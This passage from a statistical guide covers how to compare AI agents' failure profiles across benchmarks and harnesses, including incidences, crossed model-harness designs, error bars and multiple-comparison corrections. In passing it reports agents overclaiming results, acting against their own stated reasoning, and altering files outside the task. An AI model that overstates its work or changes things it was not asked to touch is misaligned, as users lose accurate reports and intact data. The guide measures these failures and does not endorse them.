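| Tasks on which it called the tool | 38.3% |
| Failures on tasks that require a tool | 57.8% |

The first figure, the incidence, is the one to use when adding up the causes of failure. The second measures the behaviour itself, because it leaves out the 20.6% of tasks on which the model never called the tool. The third is the failure share.

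Changing the denominator can also reverse a ranking. GPT-5.4-Mini ignored the tool's result on 5.5% of all tool-required tasks, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 5.1%. Among only the tasks on which each model called the tool, the rates were 6.4% for GPT-5.4-Mini and 7.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. The ranking reverses only because Qwen2.5-7B skipped the tool twice as often, and both gaps are small enough to be chance.

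When two models have the same failure rate, shares and incidences lead to the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B both handled 79.3% of the tool-required tasks correctly, but they failed in different ways. Claude skipped the tool on 15.6% of the tasks and ignored its result on 4.4%, while Qwen skipped it on 19.9% and ignored the result on 0.7%.

The largest difference appeared on the control tasks. Llama-3.1-70B answered 8.9% correctly and Qwen2.5-72B answered 98.0%, although the two models are about the same size. That gap of 89 points compares with only 16 points on the tool-required tasks. Llama-3.1-70B called a tool needlessly in 77.7% of the control tasks, and Qwen2.5-72B never did. Llama-3.1-8B also called a tool in 98.4% of the control tasks, so Soni attributes the needless calls to the model family rather than to size.

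Pooling the two sets of tasks would make the failure profile depend on how many control tasks the benchmark contains. Needless calls would make up about 38% of Llama-3.1-8B's failures with the current 250 control tasks, but about 64% with 750.

### Runs with several types of failure

When a run can have several labels, the percentages of runs with each label no longer sum to 100%, and the number of labels per run is also a result. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied the MAST failure modes to 310 runs on ITBench, where agents look for the causes of faults in a company's computer systems. Recall measures how many of the true causes an agent finds.

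| Model | Runs | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B's actions contradicted its reasoning in 94% of runs, compared with 31% for Gemini. Dividing by the number of labels would hide much of this threefold difference. If those percentages refer to failed runs, the fault makes up about 18% of GPT-OSS-120B's labels and 12% of Gemini's, a ratio of only 1.5, because GPT-OSS-120B has more labels of every kind.

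Sebin and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-120B's failures as cascades, in which a small early error leads to larger ones, and Gemini's as isolated. The counts alone cannot establish this, because five faults in one run may have separate causes and a longer run leaves more room for failure labels. Even Gemini's failed runs have more than two failure modes on average, so few of them can have a single fault.

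A fault that often appears in failed runs may be just as common in successful ones. Kimi-K2 repeated steps in over 90% of its successful runs, which is reasonable, since engineers also check the same measurement several times to see whether a system has recovered. Sebin and colleagues therefore compare how often each failure mode occurs in failed and successful runs. Gemini's failed runs showed 52% more incorrect verification than its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues call this flaw fatal in one place and recoverable in another. The comparison cannot show which is correct, because harder tasks could cause both poor verification and failure.

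*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) avoids some of these problems by dividing every count by all 800 runs (eight models on 100 tasks each). The most common pattern, in which an agent recognises a problem but does not correct it, appears in 82.5% of runs, and overclaiming appears in 78.1%. The six most common patterns together occur about 4.5 times per run. Because every model has 100 runs, a model's count for a pattern is also the percentage of its runs in which the pattern appears.

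### When a step limit becomes a type of failure

Some schemes have a separate label for runs that reach the step limit, which can take the place of a label for what the agent did wrong. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,600 office tasks in seven languages, with at most 30 steps per task. A run succeeds if it produces the required result and leaves all other existing files unchanged. Each failed run gets one of five labels: wrong output, damage to other files, reaching the step limit, repeated malformed actions, or an execution error.

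Wrong output is the largest failure category for the stronger models, while the smallest models most often fail by reaching the limit. For EuroLLM-9B, the weakest model, failures labeled as reaching the limit make up 43% of all failures. Since 89.2% of its runs failed, these failures make up about 38% of all its runs. But 58% of its runs reached the limit. Even if all of its successful runs were among them, about 9% of its runs must have reached the limit, failed and received another label. The 43% therefore depends partly on which label takes priority.

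More steps would not have helped much. When Ranaldi and colleagues raised the limit from 30 steps to 50, EuroLLM-9B's success rate rose from 10.8% to 11.9%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro's from 49.2% to 49.5%. The agents mostly used the extra steps to reread files and make unproductive edits. Reaching the limit was usually a symptom of other problems, and a higher limit would move many of these runs into other failure categories but barely change the number of failures.

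Giving each run only one failure label can also hide damage. EuroLLM-9B changed files it should have left alone in about 50% of all tasks, compared with 17.5% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, but most of EuroLLM's damage occurred in runs that also failed to produce the required result. The two models produced the required result but changed another file at similar rates, 10.7% of tasks for EuroLLM and 10.1% for Gemini. These cases make up 12% of EuroLLM's failures and 20% of Gemini's, which makes Gemini, the stronger model, look more destructive. Recording whether each fault occurred in a run would preserve this information.

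### Measuring the distance between two profiles

The simplest statistical comparison estimates the difference in incidence between two models for one type of failure at a time, with an interval around each difference. On Guardian Agent Bench, the share of scenarios with repeated calls is 3.8 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-V3.2 than for Gemini-3-Pro, with a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 6.5 points. The difference for omitted calls is close to zero, but the interval extends about 3.5 points in each direction.

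Those intervals treat the models' runs as separate samples, although both models attempted the same tasks. McNemar's test uses this pairing. Suppose model A repeats calls on 40 of 500 tasks, model B does so on 25, and 20 of these tasks are the same. Then only A repeats calls on 20 tasks, and only B does on 5. If the models were equally prone to this fault, each of these 25 tasks would be equally likely to be A's failure or B's, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. A test that ignores the pairing gives about 5%.

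Repeated runs need a different test, such as a permutation test, because ten failures on one task are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Each round of the test goes through the tasks, randomly either swapping all of A's runs with all of B's or leaving them in place, and then recalculates the difference between the models. The p-value is the share of rounds, out of several thousand, in which this difference is at least as large as the observed one.

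The same test works for a distance between whole profiles. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) uses two such distances, both of which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no category in common. If pⱼ and qⱼ are the proportions of type j in the two models, the total variation distance is

TV = ½ Σⱼ |pⱼ − qⱼ|

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

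JS = ½ Σⱼ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ qⱼ log₂(qⱼ/mⱼ)

Total variation distance is easier to interpret. The distance between the failure shares of Gemini-3-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 is 0.20, so relabelling a fifth of one model's failures would make its mix match the other's. The distance is only 0.08 if the distributions cover all runs, with success as a sixth category. Both figures are correct, but the first does not reflect how rarely either model fails.

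*WorldFailBench* (2026) also divides by all attempts. It tests whether simulated environments reproduce the failures of robot-control programs. For each task, it averages the absolute differences in incidence across failure types, so opposite differences on two tasks can't cancel out. Evaluators could compare two agents in the same way if each had enough runs per task.

Even if two models have the same underlying mix of failures, the distance between their samples is almost never zero. If that mix consists of five equally common types and each model has 20 failures, the total variation distance will average about 0.25. Gemini and DeepSeek have roughly 117 and 155 failures. With samples that large, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.09, so the observed distance of 0.20 probably reflects a real difference.

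The failure mixes of GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B are only 0.02 apart, closer than two random samples from the same mix would usually be. The models attempted the same scenarios, which may partly explain the similarity. *CritICL* (2026) also found that the error profiles of weak and strong models matched closely within a family, and much less well between families. It compared the profiles by Jensen–Shannon distance, by the ranking of error types and by overlap among the ten most common types. Along with the Llama results in ToolFailBench, this suggests that a model's family may predict its mix of failures better than its score does.

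### Comparing tasks that both models fail

Two models' mixes of failures may differ because the models fail on different tasks. A weak model fails on easy and hard tasks, while a strong one fails mainly on hard tasks. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 runs by hand, 30 by each of three models on each of ten scenarios from the KAMI benchmark. The table groups the published results by type of task.

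| Failed runs (share of the model's failures) | Files and text, 120 runs | Spreadsheet data, 90 runs | Databases, 90 runs | All 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 Small | 14 (9%) | 87 (56%) | 53 (34%) | 154 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8 (10%) | 45 (54%) | 30 (36%) | 83 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3 (8%) | 10 (26%) | 26 (67%) | 39 |

Failed database runs make up two-thirds of DeepSeek's failures and one-third of Granite's, yet DeepSeek failed half as many database runs as Granite. All of DeepSeek's failures were in four of the ten scenarios. The other six scenarios produced 83 of Granite's 154 failures, so comparing the two models' full failure profiles mostly means comparing failures on different tasks.

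Granite failed 71 times and DeepSeek 39 times on the four shared scenarios. Counting only these failures halves the gap in the share from databases, which becomes 51% for Granite and 67% for DeepSeek. One of these scenarios asks for total revenue from a database that also contains irrelevant tables. DeepSeek failed it 10 times, each time because it multiplied order amounts by product prices, although the order amounts were already the revenue. Granite failed it 11 times, at most 7 of them for this reason. This mistake makes up 26% of all DeepSeek's failures and at most 5% of Granite's, but the models make it at fairly similar rates on the scenario where it arises.

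Comparing only the tasks that both models failed discards informative cases, as matching on stages does. In one scenario, Granite tried to calculate an average by reading a spreadsheet instead of running a program, and failed all 30 times. DeepSeek succeeded all 30 times, so the comparison leaves this scenario out. The incidence of each failure type over all tasks would still show Granite's weakness, and evaluators can report it alongside the comparison of shared failures.

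Comparing labels task by task also requires each label to be reliable, whereas errors in totals can partly cancel. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) used rules to assign labels and had three language models check a sample of them. The models confirmed 77% of the labels where a majority agreed and had enough information to judge. The paper therefore uses its labels only to compare overall distributions.

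### Why strong models have poorly measured profiles

A strong model produces few failures to classify. DeepSeek V3.1 failed 39 of 300 runs, and in three of those failures it copied the requested lines from a file but left out the full stops. This error is rare, occurring in 1.0% of all runs (95% interval 0.3% to 2.9%). It accounts for 8% of the failures (95% interval about 3% to 20%), but this range is too wide to show much about how common the error is relative to DeepSeek's other failures.

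Even the wide interval for the share is too narrow, because it treats the failures as independent. A better method is to draw ten scenarios at random from the original ten, allowing duplicates, recalculate the profile, and repeat this many times. About 35% of these draws would leave out the revenue scenario, and with it a mistake that accounts for a quarter of DeepSeek's failures. A benchmark with ten other scenarios could easily have given DeepSeek a different profile.

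Estimating a share of about 20% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 246 independent failures. At the failure rates in Roig's sample, Granite would produce that many in about 480 runs and DeepSeek in about 1,900. The full KAMI dataset has around 240 runs per model in each of the ten scenarios, which would be enough for both. But more runs of the same scenarios would only give a more precise estimate of how DeepSeek fails on them, and finding out how it fails elsewhere requires new scenarios.

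Changing the instructions sometimes provides better evidence than collecting more failures. In another database scenario, DeepSeek often guessed column values or substituted a similar company when the requested one was missing. Telling it to inspect the database first and to answer zero for missing companies raised its success rate from 53% to 88%. The 35-point gain is a direct estimate of how many failures these habits caused, and it doesn't rely on labels.

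Having few failures also makes a model's errors look less varied, because a smaller sample tends to include fewer types even when the mix is the same. If 20 types are equally common, 10 failures will include about 8 of them on average, and 100 failures will include nearly all 20. This effect could contribute to the result in *ProbeLLM* (2026), an automated search for model errors. *ProbeLLM* found more clusters of failures in models with higher error rates (a correlation of 0.864) and concluded that those models fail in more diverse ways. To compare variety fairly, evaluators can repeatedly draw equal numbers of failures from each model, such as 39 of Granite's 154 to match DeepSeek's 39, and count the types in each draw.

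## Separating differences between models from harness effects and chance

The same model can succeed in one harness and fail in another. Wang and colleagues report that when Gemini's content filter blocks a reply, Gemini's own harness, Antigravity CLI, ends the session, while OpenAI's Codex resends the request and Anthropic's Claude Code asks the model to continue. On the Embodied First Exam, runs with a blocked reply succeeded 5% of the time in Antigravity CLI, but in Claude Code they succeeded about as often as other runs.

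Most published rankings cannot separate the model's effect from the harness's. In Multi-step SWE, Zeng and colleagues ran nine models in four harnesses, but ran each model in only one. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier results on nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of their chosen models in the same harness.

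### Running every model in every harness

In a crossed design, each model runs in each harness on the same tasks. Evaluators can then check whether a model does well in every harness, whether a harness does well with every model, and whether some pairs do better or worse than expected from the model's average and the harness's average.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such study so far, covering 52,168 runs on six benchmarks, with four runs per task. At its core, the study runs each of four models with each of four general-purpose harnesses (DeepAgents, OpenCode, Pi CLI and Codex CLI). A common adapter gives every model-harness pair the same tasks, tool permissions, resource budgets and termination conditions, but each harness keeps its own prompts, memory management and recovery rules. The study can therefore compare whole harnesses, but it cannot show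 which part of a harness caused a difference.

Zhang and colleagues measure how reliably a pair finishes a run separately from how often it solves the task. The valid completion rate (VCR) is

VCR = (1/n) Σ NᵢVᵢ

where n is the number of runs, Nᵢ is 1 if run i ended normally, and Vᵢ is 1 if it left something that the evaluator could grade. The work can be wrong and still count. A crash, a timeout or a missing output file makes the run invalid.

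The interaction residual measures how far a pair departs from what the averages predict:

Δ = (pair's VCR) − (model's average) − (harness's average) + (overall average)

The table gives VCRs averaged over six benchmarks for the three models that ran on all of them, with the residual in brackets.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 60.6% (−1.2) | 91.7% (+7.9) | 73.0% (−3.4) | 71.9% (−3.3) | 74.3% |
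| Kimi K2.7 | 59.7% (−5.1) | 83.1% (−3.7) | 87.9% (+8.7) | 78.3% (+0.1) | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 79.3% (+6.3) | 90.7% (−4.2) | 82.1% (−5.3) | 89.5% (+3.2) | 85.4% |
| Average | 66.5% | 88.5% | 81.0% | 79.9% | 79.0% |

MiniMax is 4.7 points below the overall average, and OpenCode is 9.5 points above it. If these differences simply added, MiniMax on OpenCode would have a VCR of 83.8%. Its actual VCR is 91.7%, which leaves a residual of 7.9 points. Ten of the twelve residuals have a 95% interval that excludes zero, far more than chance would produce.

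A model-harness pair can have an overall residual near zero because large residuals on different benchmarks cancel out. Kimi in Codex CLI has an overall residual of 0.1, but its residual is −17.6 points on SWE-bench-45, a set of 45 difficult software repairs, and +14.4 on LOCA-Bench, which tests long plans with many tools. Residuals also depend on which models are in the table. Adding DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview to the SWE-bench-45 comparison changes MiniMax's residual in DeepAgents from −2.3 to −8.9, although MiniMax's own results do not change.

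A high VCR also does not guarantee good work. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work over several days, all of Kimi's runs in Codex CLI ended validly, but their average score was 12 out of 100. In DeepAgents only 53% ended validly, but the average score was 59. Kimi's reasoning sometimes described an action, but the model then sent neither an action nor any text. This fault explains little of the difference in scores. It occurred in 7% of runs in Codex CLI, 41% in Pi CLI and none in the other two harnesses, and within Codex CLI and Pi CLI the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the rest.

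### Where the ranking changes with the harness

The solve rates on SWE-bench-45 show how much the choice of harness can matter.

| Solve rate on SWE-bench-45 | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1% | 32.2% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1% | 62.8% | 52.2% | 30.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6% | 48.9% | 42.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% | 26.7% |

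MiniMax looks about twice as good as DeepSeek in OpenCode, but DeepSeek leads by 5.5 points in Codex CLI. With only 45 tasks, that lead could be chance, so it is safe to conclude only that MiniMax's lead disappears. Kimi falls from second place in OpenCode to last in Codex CLI, largely because only 39% of its Codex CLI runs ended validly, compared with 95% in OpenCode. If its valid runs had succeeded as often as they did in OpenCode, it would have solved about 20% of all its Codex CLI runs. The remaining ten points of the drop must come from worse work in the runs that did finish.

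LOCA-Bench has a clearer reversal. In Codex CLI, MiniMax solves 87.0% of runs and Kimi solves 54.0%, while in Pi CLI, MiniMax solves 12.7% and Kimi solves 34.3%. Both gaps exceed three standard errors even if the four runs of each task are counted as one. Codex CLI is the best harness for all four models on this benchmark, so a harness that is good for one kind of work can be poor for another.

In the Embodied First Exam, Wang and colleagues moved three strong models between harnesses on the 456 tests of the Standard setting.

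| Solve rate | Codex | Claude Code | Antigravity CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% | 22% | not run |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26% | 25% | not run |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29% | 25% | 24% |

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 8 points in Codex but trails it by 3 in Claude Code. The 3-point gap could be chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain Astra's 12-point drop from Codex to Claude Code (p < 0.001). Most of that drop appears before the agent uses any resets, so differences in how the harnesses handle second attempts don't explain most of it.

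Codex and Claude Code each support only their own provider's request format, so the researchers used an adapter to translate requests for models from other providers. The adapter also changed the system prompt. Some of Astra's drop in performance may be due to the adapter rather than to Claude Code. However, Gemini also ran in Claude Code through an adapter and did no worse than in its own harness, so using an adapter does not always reduce performance.

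Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for 21,730 runs in total. Most benchmarks had a single harness, so the design is only partly crossed. On Online Mind2Web, a set of website tasks with two harnesses, Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct. On two other benchmarks, a specialised harness did better than a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific results and 11 of 12 on software repair, although it usually cost more. These models date from 2025, but the newer studies show the same pattern.

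### Why one study found almost no effect

Naik and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on Guardian Agent Bench. They ran six models in LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara and judged that the choice among the three had minimal impact. Each model's average score varied by 1.1 to 3.7 points across the three, while the best and worst models differed by 7 to 12 points. Each failure type's share of all failures also changed by no more than 3.3 points.

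Task length is probably one reason for the conflict. These scenarios average about two dependent rounds of tool calls, so a harness has little history to manage, few errors to recover from, and few turns over which its small faults can add up.

The three frameworks also do less than a coding harness. Naik and colleagues gave each the same system prompt, tools and user request through a common interface, which removed many of the differences that Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept. Zhang and colleagues' results on VitaBench, which simulates customer services, support this explanation. For that benchmark, they switched off the harnesses' built-in tools and let agents act only through the benchmark's functions. Almost every run ended validly, and a model's solve rate varied by 4 to 11 points across harnesses, compared with 5 to 38 on SWE-bench-45 and 28 to 74 on LOCA-Bench.

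Averages over domains may also hide some of the framework's effect. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 86.0 on email scenarios in LlamaIndex and 69.0 in LangChain, but other domains offset this. Most of the paper's researchers work for Vectara, which makes one of the three frameworks, so an independent repetition would be useful, although a finding of no difference does not favour their product.

Naik and colleagues could test the first explanation with their existing results by calculating the gap between frameworks separately for scenarios with one round, two rounds and so on. If length is the cause, the gap should widen as the number of rounds increases. Until someone runs this test, their finding applies to short tasks in simple harnesses, and evaluators of long tasks should assume that the harness matters.

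### Conditions to match or report

Under the same time limit, a model that responds slowly gets fewer turns, and a busy server can slow it further. A token limit avoids this problem but puts models that write long reasoning at a disadvantage. In the Embodied First Exam, every agent had the same time limit for a given task, and no run reached its token budget. An average Standard run by GPT-6 Astra still cost $27.10 at list prices, about four times as much as one by Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. Astra therefore led under equal time limits, but these results do not show which model would lead at equal cost.

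Turn limits raise a similar problem, because a harness that can send five tool calls in one turn can do more in 30 turns than one that sends one call per turn. Even a careful study can leave small differences between harnesses. On AgentSkillOS, one of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks, all runs had a one-hour limit, but some harnesses also stopped a run after 15 minutes without activity.

Reasoning effort is hard to match across providers. Kapoor and colleagues set "high" effort to 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI does not publish what its settings mean. In their study, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons that held the model, harness and benchmark fixed. This is limited evidence against extra reasoning, because the 21 include ties and a fair coin gives at least 21 heads in 36 tosses about one time in five. But it does show that evaluators cannot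 assume a model performs best at its highest setting.

Scores should also be compared at the same number of attempts per task. On SWE-bench-45, MiniMax in OpenCode solved 82.2% of tasks at least once in four runs, but only 62.8% of all its runs succeeded. For GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, the figures were 86.7% and 65.6%. Comparing MiniMax's best-of-four score with GPT-5.5's average would make MiniMax in OpenCode look about 17 points better, although it scored lower on both measures.

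Evaluators also have to decide what to do with runs that crash. Kapoor and colleagues found barriers such as a crashing browser or missing file in about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. Some barriers affect only certain models. When OpenAI removed one setting from the interface for o3 and o4-mini, several harnesses stopped working with those models. Providers can also replace a model without changing its name, so reports should give the run dates as well as the model and harness versions.

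For solve rates, Wang and colleagues rerun any attempt that ends in an infrastructure error and count attempts stopped by a content filter as failures. For their analysis of failure types, however, they leave out runs that a filter ended or that submitted nothing. In the Privileged setting, this removes 163 of Gemini 4 Argon's 221 failures but only one of GPT-6 Astra's. Gemini's failure profile in that setting covers only about a quarter of its failures, so comparing it with Astra's could mislead even if every label is correct. They report the number of excluded runs for each model, which lets readers see the problem.

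### Whether a gap could be chance

In the invented example with easy and hard tasks, model A passes the last stage in 40 of the 50 runs that reach it, and B passes in 58 of 80. The standard error of a rate p from n independent runs is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives 5.7 points for A's 80% and 5.0 for B's 72.5%. The standard error of the gap is √(5.7² + 5.0²), or 7.5 points, the same size as the gap itself. The 95% interval runs from about 7 points in B's favour to 22 in A's. These runs cannot show which model is better at the last stage, even before any correction for the harder tasks that B reaches.

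An interval for the difference between two models' scores is a better test than the common check of whether their separate intervals overlap, which can miss real differences. On Multi-step SWE, the intervals for Claude Opus 5.5 (11.6% to 25.7%) and GPT-6 Astra (2.9% to 12.0%) overlap slightly, but the gap of 11.6 points is about 2.7 times its standard error. A gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time if the two models were equally good.

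Both models attempted the same tasks, which usually makes the comparison more precise. A very hard task lowers both solve rates, and the effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. For paired results on T tasks,

SE² of the difference = (variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance)/T

where the covariance is positive if the models tend to succeed on the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing language models in this way.

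Zhang and colleagues resample whole tasks because repeated runs of the same task tend to be similar. For each task drawn, they keep every run by every model-harness pair. They repeat this for 2,000 rounds and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The method works equally well for stage pass rates and failure incidences, as long as all stages of a run stay together.

Their results show that intervals are narrower with more tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro in its own harness beat GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI by 5 points on the 45 tasks of SWE-bench-45, but the interval for the difference included zero. On the 400 tasks of VitaBench, it led by 7.6 points, with an interval of 4.2 to 10.9. Neither interval accounts for changes in harness version or choice of benchmark.

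### More runs or more tasks

An agent's results vary because tasks differ in difficulty and because the same agent can succeed and fail on the same task. If σ²_B is the variance between tasks, σ²_W the average variance between runs of one task, T the number of tasks and K the number of runs for each, then

SE² = (σ²_B + σ²_W/K)/T

More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

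The published interval for Claude Opus 5.5 on Multi-step SWE implies a standard error of about 3.6 points. If its 276 runs were independent, the standard error would be 2.3 points. The 276 runs therefore carry about as much information as 117 independent ones. Solving for the two variances gives roughly 0.069 between tasks and 0.082 between runs of the same task, from which one can estimate how precise other designs would be.

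| Design (estimated for Claude Opus 5.5) | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 69 tasks, 1 run each | 69 | 4.7 points |
| 69 tasks, 4 runs each (the actual design) | 276 | 3.6 points |
| 69 tasks, unlimited runs | unlimited | 3.2 points |
| 138 tasks, 4 runs each | 552 | 2.5 points |
| 276 tasks, 1 run each | 276 | 2.3 points |

New tasks help more than new runs, but they take far more work to build. Repeated runs have uses that the table leaves out, such as measuring how consistent an agent is. The variance between tasks matters only for predicting how the model would do on other tasks of this kind. For a company that cares only about these 69 tasks, the standard error of the actual design is about 1.7 points, and further runs would keep reducing it.

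A single run per task, as in the Embodied First Exam, gives no way to separate the two sources of variation. GPT-6 Astra's 12-point fall is still reliable because it is based on 456 tests, but the list of tests that only one agent solved would probably change in a second round.

### How many runs a ten-point difference needs

Fewer runs are still on track at later stages of a task, so pass rates there are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 started 276 runs of Multi-step SWE, of which about 151 were on track in the first fifth of the task and about 53 in the last. Grok 4.7 had about 36 and 4. If the true conditional pass rate at a late stage were 80%, the standard error would be 5.5 points with 53 independent runs and 20 points with 4. The real uncertainty is larger because the remaining runs come from a small set of tasks and so are not independent. Opus's 51 successful runs covered only 22 tasks.

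Evaluators can work out the required number of runs in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, each model needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/d²

independent runs. The table applies this to true rates of 70% and 80%.

| Situation (calculated) | What each model needs |
|---|---|
| Independent runs that reach the stage | 290 runs |
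| Only half of all runs reach the stage | 580 runs started |
| Four runs per task, as similar to each other as those of Claude Opus 5.5 | 690 runs that reach the stage, on about 170 tasks |
| One run per task by both models, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results | 147 tasks that both reach |

Pairing halves the number of runs in the last row, but only on tasks where both models reach the stage, so it reintroduces the selection problem of matched comparisons. The invented sample of 50 and 80 runs is much too small to detect a ten-point difference and would reliably detect only a gap of about 21 points or larger.

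Showing that a harness helps one model more than another takes more runs than comparing two models on the same harness. An evaluator has to estimate the harness's effect on each model and subtract one estimate from the other. This doubles the variance, so each of the four model-harness pairs needs twice as many runs to detect a difference of the same size. A study with enough runs to rank models may have too few to show which model suits which harness.

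### Allowing for many comparisons

Comparing models by stage and failure type produces many tests, and some will look significant by chance. Nine models form 36 pairs. Comparing each pair at four stages and on five failure types gives 324 tests. If the models were identical, about 16 of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level.

In the email domain of Guardian Agent Bench, for example, LlamaIndex and LangChain differ by 17 points. If their results are treated as independent samples of 117 scenarios each, a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.15% of the time. But it is the largest of 108 gaps, across six models, six domains and three pairs of frameworks. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the probability by the number of tests, which gives 16%. A paired test on the individual scenarios might still confirm the difference, but the published averages are not enough to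 do so.

Holm's method guards against false positives as well as Bonferroni does but misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. For the four harness swaps in the Embodied First Exam, the first threshold is 0.0125, and GPT-6 Astra's p-value passes it at below 0.001. Gemini 4 Argon's gain from running in Codex has a p-value of 0.02, which narrowly misses the second threshold of 0.0167.

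The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient than Holm's. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, instead of the chance of making even one. Its second threshold here would be 0.025, so Gemini's gain would count as statistically significant. This method suits a search for weaknesses to investigate further, where a few false leads do little harm. Holm's method is better for a published claim that one model beats another.

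Stage results and failure labels from the same runs are also related, since a run that fails at stage 1 cannot fail at stage 4. To allow for this in a permutation test, the evaluator can recalculate every stage and label comparison in each round and record the largest difference relative to its standard error. An observed difference, scaled the same way, is statistically significant only if it exceeds the recorded value in at least 95% of the rounds.

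A correction for multiple comparisons works only if the evaluator counts every test, including those that found nothing. Zhang and colleagues state that they did not adjust their intervals for the number of comparisons, so readers can adjust for this themselves. The simplest protection is to choose one or two main comparisons before running the models, such as the solve rate and the success rate at the stage expected to be hardest, and to present all other results as hypotheses to test in the next experiment.

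## Combining the results into a single score

In the invented example, models A and B both have a solve rate of 45%. If the evaluator instead averages the share of runs that pass each stage, A scores 52% and B scores 79%. Both scoring methods use the same 200 runs and differ only in how much credit a run gets for finishing part of the task.

### The main formulas

Many scores for a task with n stages have the form

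score = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ

where Sₖ is the on-track rate at stage k and the weights wₖ add up to 1. The solve rate puts all the weight on the last stage. Equal weights give the average share of stages that a run completes. (If agents can also earn credit for stages they pass after a failure, stage pass rates replace the on-track rates, and the solve rate is no longer a special case.)

| Score (invented example) | Model A | Model B |
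|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 45% | 45% |
| Equal weight on each stage | 52% | 79% |
| Half the weight on the last stage | 50% | 68% |
| Stages won against the other model, with a tie counting half | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Average share of the better model's rate | 70% | 100% |
| Geometric mean of the four rates | 52% | 76% |

For language-model agents, the equal-weight score goes back to Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, who called it the progress rate. Most open models of the time solved almost none of the tasks, so success rates could barely tell them apart. For a task with K subgoals, the progress rate after t turns is

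rₜ = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) Σₖ f(sᵢ, gₖ)

where f is 1 if the state of the environment at turn i meets subgoal gₖ, and 0 otherwise. Because the formula takes the maximum, an agent keeps credit for work that it later undoes. Where a task has no clear subgoals but a measurable end state, such as a finished spreadsheet, the score is the similarity between the current state and the target.

To check the measure, four of the researchers rated the progress of 60 runs on each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic scores. Their ratings had a correlation above 0.95 with the automatic scores on every task. The progress rate therefore matches people's sense of how far a run got, but not necessarily how much a partial result is worth.

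Two pairs of models show the advantage and the drawback of the progress rate. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b had success rates too close to separate them clearly (2.1% and 3.9%), but their progress rates were further apart (18.9% and 24.6%). CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress rate than CodeLlama-13b (30.0% to 25.8%) but a lower success rate (7.6% to 10.0%). In tasks that involved tools, the larger model often failed to issue the command that ends the task. Ma and colleagues regard this as a quirk that the progress rate rightly excludes, but a user still waiting for an answer would consider it a failure.

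Progress on one task may also mean something different from progress on another, so averaging progress rates across tasks can combine quantities that aren't comparable. In a simulated web shop, Llama2-13b had a progress rate of 63.5% and a success rate of 10.8%. In simulated household chores, its progress rate was 7.8% and its success rate was zero.

Pass@k gives credit for a single success. If c of n runs of a task succeed, then

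pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

averaged over tasks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A task that a model solves once in four runs counts as 25% toward the solve rate and 100% toward pass@4, so pass@k favours a model whose successes are spread over many tasks. In Multi-step SWE, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol tie on solve rate with 28 solved runs each, but Gemini has the higher pass@4 because its successes covered 19 tasks and Sol's covered 15. Gemini even beats Claude Fable 5.1 on pass@4, although Fable solved 49 runs, because those runs covered only 17 tasks.

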